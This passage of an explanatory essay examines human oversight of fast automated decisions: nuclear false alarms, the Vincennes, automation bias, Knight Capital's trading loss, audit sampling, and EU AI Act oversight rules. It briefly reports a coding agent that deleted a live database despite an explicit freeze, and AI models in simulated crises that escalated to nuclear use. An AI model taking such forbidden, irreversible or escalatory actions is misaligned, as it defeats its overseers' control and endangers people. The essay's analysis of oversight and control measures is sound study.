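The Soviet case depended much more on one person. On 26 September 1983, satellites reported one US missile launch and then four more, and the computer rated the alert's reliability "highest". Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had no fixed time limit, but a missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, so every minute he spent thinking left his leaders one minute less. Radar operators told him they saw nothing. His instructions were to rely on the computer, but he reported a malfunction. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013),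 he says he thought the odds that the alert was real were 50-50, and he knew he was right only when nothing had happened 23 minutes later.

The blank radar screens were weaker evidence than the blank sensor feeds in America, because ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, well into its flight. Soviet designers had wanted satellites and radars to confirm each other, but the Soviet Union never completed its radar network, as Podvig (1994) explains. Petrov also told *The Washington Post* in 1999 that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. So his judgement prevented the false report, and he had to go against procedure to follow that judgement. It is unknown whether his superiors would have launched if he had reported an attack.

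Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly evaluated the bad data. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officers might have been more nervous, and might even have launched bombers, if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political dispute. False alarms can also make people doubt real ones. Brown told President Carter he was determined to prevent this, and Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of bad data.

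### How decision time enters estimates of accidental war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often the United States or Russia might launch missiles because of a false alarm. It defines decision time as the time leaders have before an incoming attack could prevent a coordinated response. This can be up to half an hour for a missile launched from the other country, but is practically zero for one launched from a nearby submarine.

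In their model, the time officers take to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with an average of y minutes. If the decision time is w minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when it runs out is

e^(−w/y).

If alarms take four minutes on average to resolve, 37% are unresolved after four minutes, 5% after 12 and 0.2% after 25. Extending deliberation from four minutes to 12 therefore removes most of the danger from this source, and each further minute removes less.

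Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm periods both countries wait for satellites and radar to agree before considering a launch, but that in a crisis one kind of sensor is enough. Relying on one kind gives leaders more minutes to decide but removes the second check at a time when they are already more inclined to believe an alarm.

The median estimate is a 0.9% chance each year of a launch caused by a false alarm, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%. If both countries kept their missile submarines far enough away that the missiles took as long to arrive as land-based ones, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, or from 0.3% to 0.03% if leaders believed alarms only in a crisis. Having both countries secretly lower their alert level half of the time would cut the median from 0.9% to 0.5%.

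The relative effects are more useful than the totals. The model takes its false-alarm rates from US records for 1977–1983 and assumes that the Russian system works in much the same way. It also has to estimate how often people will mishandle a serious alarm, which they have not yet done. It does this by treating every failure rate as equally likely at first, then adjusting for the record of past alarms. If people have handled all n alarms correctly, the average estimated failure rate is 1/(n + 2). Four serious alarms without a disaster would give one in six, which is probably too high, but four successes are too few to rule it out.

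### When people misjudge in the minutes they have

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might.

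The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. The captain of a nearby US frigate had decided that the same aircraft was not a threat. So the crew had the evidence they needed, and reading an altitude takes a few seconds. Another minute might have helped, but a colleague or a program that compared what people were saying with what the radar showed would probably have helped more.

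The crew of the Vincennes disregarded correct information from a machine. Automation bias is the opposite mistake of following a machine's incorrect output or overlooking what it fails to flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students without it. They also followed its incorrect advice when other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it. Automation bias may partly explain why Anthropic's testers approved so many dangerous commands.

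Giving reviewers more time doesn't necessarily prevent automation bias. Rieger and Manzey, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), asked people to look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage and gave them either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. People did worse with less time if they worked alone or saw the computer's advice first. If they examined the image before seeing the advice, having less time didn't measurably hurt their performance. But in most conditions, people with the computer's advice still did worse than the computer alone. An organisation that wants an independent human check should therefore probably show reviewers the evidence before the computer's advice.

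### What extra time adds

Psychologists have measured the trade-off between speed and accuracy by making people answer after different delays. Wayne Wickelgren's 1977 review describes the usual result with the curve

accuracy = λ × (1 − e^(−β(t − δ))),

where t is the time allowed, δ the time before people do better than guessing, β the speed at which they then improve and λ the best they can do with the evidence they have. If δ is one minute and β is 0.5 per minute, people reach 63% of their best performance after three minutes, 86% after five and 98% after nine. The experiments mostly lasted seconds, so these minutes are only an illustration. Thinking for longer moves a person along the curve, but only new evidence can raise λ. For the officers at SAC, the blank sensor feeds did that.

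The benefit of deliberation also varies with the task. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) compared the first move that chess players considered with the one they chose after deliberating, and found that both experts and weaker players improved significantly, on easy problems as well as hard ones. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues gave young doctors 20 written cases. One group, told to be quick, took 69 seconds per case and got 44.5% right. Another, told to be careful and reflective, took 89 seconds and got 45.0% right. The second group spent only 20 seconds longer per case, and the two groups took the test in different years. Still, it makes sense that deliberation helped more in chess, because a player can work out what follows from a position, while a doctor who doesn't recognise a disease will learn little by rereading the case.

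A pause can help even when nobody deliberates. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the price of US share-index futures fell by 1.7% in 15 seconds, and the Chicago exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Staff of the two US market regulators later found that selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared during the halt. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate a crash, but the halt interrupted programs that were reacting to one another and gave other traders a chance to enter. It covered only the futures, so many individual shares kept falling, and some traded for a penny.

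### When delay is worth its price

The rule for the Patriot crew's choice between firing and waiting fits any alarm. Let q again be the chance that the alarm is real, s the chance that waiting would expose a false one, H the harm from acting on a false alarm and D the extra harm from waiting if the alarm is real. Waiting is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × s × H > q × D.

For an unconfirmed missile alarm in an ordinary year, q is 0.01%, so waiting for a second check that exposes 99% of false alarms is worthwhile unless D is nearly 10,000 times H or more. In the two-week crisis, q is 21%, and waiting is worthwhile unless D is about four times H or more. If the check confirms the crisis alarm, q rises to 96%, and waiting for another check is worthwhile only if D is less than about 4% of H.

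D may well be that small for a country whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack, since launching them immediately doesn't stop the missiles already in flight. D is larger for a country that would lose most of its weapons in the first strike, which is a reason to make those weapons harder to destroy.

The same rule can favour acting at once. When SAC's crews started their engines, H was small because the crews could shut them down again, while bombers caught on the ground in a real attack would have been lost. Hart and Goldwater called the order prudent for this reason. The order still carried some risk, because Soviet officers might have noticed the alert and responded with one of their own.

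Delay does more harm than good when s is close to zero. If no new evidence will arrive and the reviewer already understands the existing evidence, waiting will not expose a false alarm but will give a real attacker more time.

### AI models and human control of nuclear weapons

An AI model that replaced the duty officer might also be affected by time pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much further when the game had a deadline.

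The deadline limited the number of turns but not the models' thinking time, so the result reflects fear of losing by a certain date more than hurried reasoning. The games also had no human players for comparison, and all three developers have since released stronger models. Payne's models received accurate accounts of each other's moves, so the games don't show whether a model would recognise a false alarm. A useful test would give models and officers the displays of June 1980, including the blank sensor feeds, and compare how often each group believed the attack was real.

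In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

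The word "informing" matters because officers stopped the alarms of 1979 and 1980 while they were still interpreting the data, before any president had a decision to make. A commitment that covered only the final decision would allow AI to do all of that earlier work and give a president only its conclusion. None of these commitments sets a minimum time for the decision or requires a second, independent sensor.

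## Limits set in advance and audits afterwards

Officers who doubt a missile warning have a few minutes to compare it with readings from other sensors. A trading program may send thousands of orders in that time, too many for anyone to examine one by one. People can still control such a program by setting limits on it in advance and auditing its actions afterwards.

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent grant refunds. The shop can keep people in charge without making customers wait for approval:

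1. Managers set limits of $200 per refund and $5,000 an hour in total.
2. Separate software enforces the limits and passes larger requests to a person.
3. The software records every refund and the reason for it.
4. An auditor examines a random sample each month.
5. Managers use the results to change the limits or the agent.

The hourly limit also caps losses from faults that nobody foresaw. If the agent starts refunding everyone at midnight and nobody notices until eight, the shop loses at most $40,000.

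An agent can break a limit that is only stated in its instructions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating live data from development work and making it easier to undo an agent's actions, which are protections that work even if an agent ignores its instructions.

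### Rules for automated trading

US brokers have had to set such limits since 2011. Under Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", a broker's systems must block any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, has an abnormal price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that, at least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

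The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, which took effect in January 2018, are more specific. Firms need limits on the price, value and number of orders, a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and alerts that reach staff within five seconds. After a trading strategy has repeated a preset number of times, the system switches it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms assess their own compliance every year.

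A computer can run these checks in a tiny fraction of the time a person would need. Because every broker in a market has to run them, none falls behind its rivals by doing so.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of US share trading. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer's order and split it into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, SMARS kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. The fault had developed over nine years:

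- **2003:** Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
- **2005:** Engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once an order was complete. They did not retest it.
- **July 2012:** Engineers installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. It reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers and missed the eighth, and no procedure required a colleague to check.
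- **1 August, 8:01 a.m.:** Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error called "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, the old code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up over half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Closing these positions cost Knight over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

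Knight had limits, but they did not stop the orders. The account where the unwanted trades collected had a limit of $2 million, but no software blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. Knight would have lost roughly $140,000 if it had stopped there, assuming the same percentage loss. Another control capped the price of orders, but not for orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

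Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits or give alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

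Knight had several days to check the installation and 89 minutes to act on the first email, so it didn't need anyone to approve 4 million trades in 45 minutes, which would have been impossible. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the new code could have prevented the disaster.

When Knight first assessed its controls under the rule, it mostly listed those it already had and confirmed that they worked. Neither then nor in its later regular reviews did Knight consider whether it needed controls in case SMARS itself failed. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on test data. Knight fixed that system without looking for similar gaps elsewhere. The chief executive's 2012 certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error that he did not notice.

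Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as the first enforcement action under the market access rule. It shows how limits can fail, but how often they succeed is hard to know because firms have little reason to announce that their software blocked a bad order.

### Rules written before an emergency

Armed forces also make decisions in advance, through rules of engagement that set out when and against whom troops may use force. Commanders and lawyers can spend weeks writing rules that a soldier then has two seconds to apply. But the soldier still has to judge whether the situation fits the rule, for example whether an approaching driver means to attack. Software can only apply the definitions it has, and in 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British jet that fit its broad definition of an enemy missile.

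Israel issues public missile warnings without waiting for a human decision. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that a radar detection can trigger a warning within seconds because the authorities wrote the rules beforehand and have tested them against thousands of real launches, and they want Golden Dome to follow the same approach.

Public warnings are much easier to automate than interceptors, though. A false warning mostly means people spend some time in a shelter, while destroying another country's rocket by mistake could start a war. Israel has also been able to learn from many real attacks. The United States can rehearse with simulations, but it cannot test its rules for a large missile attack under real conditions until one happens.

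### What a random sample can find

If a share p of decisions is faulty, a random sample of n decisions contains at least one faulty one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of documents are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An office that produces 400 documents a day produces 8,000 in 20 working days. At fifteen minutes each, reading them all takes 2,000 hours, while reading 300 takes 75. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of documents, so the audit would still take 75 hours if the office produced ten times as many.

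| Share of decisions that are faulty | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

Random audits are good at finding common faults but almost useless for finding very rare ones. Even an auditor who examined every decision would find a rare disaster only after it had happened. Organisations have to prevent such disasters with limits, or with human review if there is time.

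The figures in the table are for an auditor who recognises every fault. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs to sample 598 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of decisions.

An audit also corrects much less than a full review. If 1% of the 8,000 documents are faulty, reviewers who read them all and catch three in four of the 80 faulty documents stop 60. The audit sample contains only about three. The other 77 or so remain in use unless the auditor works out what caused those three errors and the office searches for similar cases.

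### Which actions need approval

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes "action envelopes" for security decisions that software must take before a person could review them. An accountable person defines which actions the software may take alone and within what bounds. Those actions should normally be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The software may not take any action outside the envelope without approval, even when there is no time to wait for it.

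To decide how much autonomy to allow the software, the organisation considers how much harm an error would do, how quickly someone could undo it, and whether there is time for review. It also considers whether an independent test can check the result and whether an attacker could manipulate the information the software uses. For example, software could block a suspicious internet address by itself if the block expires automatically. A person would have to approve any change to the code that controls logins or to the limits on the software's autonomy.

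The ban on urgent actions outside the envelope is the most demanding part of the proposal, because doing nothing can also be dangerous. A warship that could not take any irreversible action without approval could lose its only chance to stop a missile. According to the paper, which covers only software security, physical systems need separate treatment.

Nobody has tested the proposed framework in an experiment. It predicts that when there are many actions, auditing a sample of bounded actions will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. Anthropic's paid testers performed poorly at approving agents' commands, which makes this plausible, but a proper test would compare both arrangements on the same decisions.

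### Using audits to decide when to automate fraud checks

A payment company might automatically approve transactions with a low fraud score, block those with a high score and send the rest to analysts. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes using random audits to decide how many transactions such a company may handle automatically.

The company first sets a limit, such as no more than 2% fraud among automatically approved payments. It then audits a random sample of payments and calculates an upper estimate of the fraud rate, adding one margin for chance and another for changes since the audits. If the upper estimate is below the limit, software may approve similar payments. Otherwise, analysts review them.

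Deng simulated this on past transactions. On one day in a set of online payments, 85 (1.3%) of the 6,643 audited payments available as evidence were fraudulent. The margin for chance raised the estimate to 1.9%, and Deng set the margin for change to zero, so the estimate stayed just below the limit. Software therefore approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of those the software had approved. The actual fraud rate among the approved payments was 1.5%.

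Raising the audit rate first reduced the share of payments that people had to examine, then increased it. When the company audited 5% of payments, people had to examine 27% of all payments because there was too little evidence to automate more. At an audit rate of 10%, they examined 23%, but at 30% the audits themselves raised the total to 38%.

The method's weakest part is its margin for change in the fraud rate. Deng proves that past audits cannot establish the current fraud rate unless the company assumes something about how fast that rate can change, since criminals may have switched methods last week. In the online payments data, software handled 84% of transactions if the company assumed no change, but only 5% if it assumed that the fraud rate could rise each day by 2.5% of the limit.

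Assuming too little change is dangerous. In the worst of Deng's simulations, the risk was rising but the company made no allowance for it, and the method approved unsafe automation almost every time. In another test, software still handled 99% of a set of synthetic bank-account applications despite a large margin for change, which Deng had expected to send all of them back to people. A margin that stops automation in one system may therefore not stop it in another.

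A limit on the number of frauds can also hide large losses. In a set of European card payments, fraud's share of the money that software approved was about three times its share of the number of approved transactions.

### Testing whether people understand AI-written research

An auditor can check whether code works without finding out whether anyone understands it. This matters at AI companies, where AI systems write most of the new code and people are still responsible for deciding what to release. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing the researchers as well as their work.

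Independent auditors would choose an experiment or a system change, study it and call the researchers responsible to a meeting at short notice. The researchers would have to explain, without using AI, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They wouldn't have to explain everything about how a model behaves, because nobody can do that yet.

If a team failed an audit, the company would pause any release that depended on the audited work until the team could explain it. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance.

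Nobody has tried these audits yet. To show why companies might need them, Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes that showed signs of AI use and by 54% for other changes. This suggests reviewers are paying less attention to each line, though a long and repetitive change may need fewer comments per line.

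Unlike an approval step, which delays all work, comprehension audits would delay only the work that failed. But a pause just before a release could be very damaging, so a company in a close race would have a reason to make the audit questions easier. Bodkin and colleagues recognise this risk and think the best protection would be rules that bind all the competing companies. Even a strict audit would not guarantee safe code, since a researcher can understand a design well and still overlook a fault.

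### When limits and audits are not enough

People can write good limits only if they have some idea of what might go wrong. Knight's staff had thought about orders at the wrong price but not about a router that never stopped. A cap on total losses covers many unforeseen causes, but such caps work only for harm that software can measure as it happens. A cap on unfair hiring decisions would be hard to write, because the software would need to identify which decisions were unfair.

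Audits work best when the harm is reversible. If an auditor finds in June that an office wrongly refused a benefit in May, the office can pay the arrears, but nobody can reverse a death caused by a wrong decision. When a decision is irreversible and there is enough time for human review, limits and audits are a poor substitute for that review.

Checks also need to fail in different cases from the system they are checking. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases and an automated checker misses 10% of errors. If the two are independent, 0.2% of all cases contain an error that gets through. But suppose both struggle with the same tenth of cases:

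| | System is wrong | Checker would miss the error | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases (90%) | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Hard cases (10%) | 11% | 55% | 6.05% |
| Average | 2% | 10% | 0.65% |

More than three times as many errors get through, although neither the system's nor the checker's average record has changed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that two AI models trained on similar data may share weaknesses in this way, even if different companies made them. It cites an experiment in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. A test that doesn't use AI, such as a fixed spending limit, is more likely to fail in different cases from the system it checks.

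Finally, the auditors have to understand the system well enough to recognise a fault. Knight had reviewers, written procedures and a yearly certificate, but its reviewers were unsure whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

### Whether this counts as human control

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 14 of the Act, in the European Commission's text as of July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it.

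Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The two-person check does not apply to police, border or asylum work if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

A company that only set limits and audited a sample each month would probably not comply, because somebody must be able to intervene while the system is running. But when each decision takes a millisecond, a stop button can only prevent later decisions, because the one that prompted someone to press it has already been made.

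The requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act this summer, partly because technical standards were late, but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

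Some legal scholars doubt that such requirements achieve much. Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

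Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to a system without deciding what that person's role is. The person might be there to correct errors, explain a decision, take responsibility or treat the people affected with dignity. Someone with the time and training for one of these roles may be poorly suited to another.

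This distinction helps explain why people disagree about limits and audits. If the purpose of review is to prevent errors, a manager who sets an enforced spending cap may have more control than a clerk who approves a thousand payments without reading them. The manager can also take responsibility for the cap. But neither the cap nor a monthly audit ensures that a person has considered a rejected applicant's case.

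An appeal can help someone who was wrongly rejected without delaying everyone else. Suppose a lender's AI system rejects 10,000 applications a year, 100 of them wrongly. An audit of 300 rejections will probably find a few of these mistakes, but about 97 of the 100 people will get no direct help from it. If 600 applicants appeal and a loan officer spends an hour on each case, the lender needs 600 hours of human review a year, compared with 10,000 hours to review every rejection. Wrongly rejected applicants who don't know they can appeal, or who assume the computer was right, will still go without a loan.
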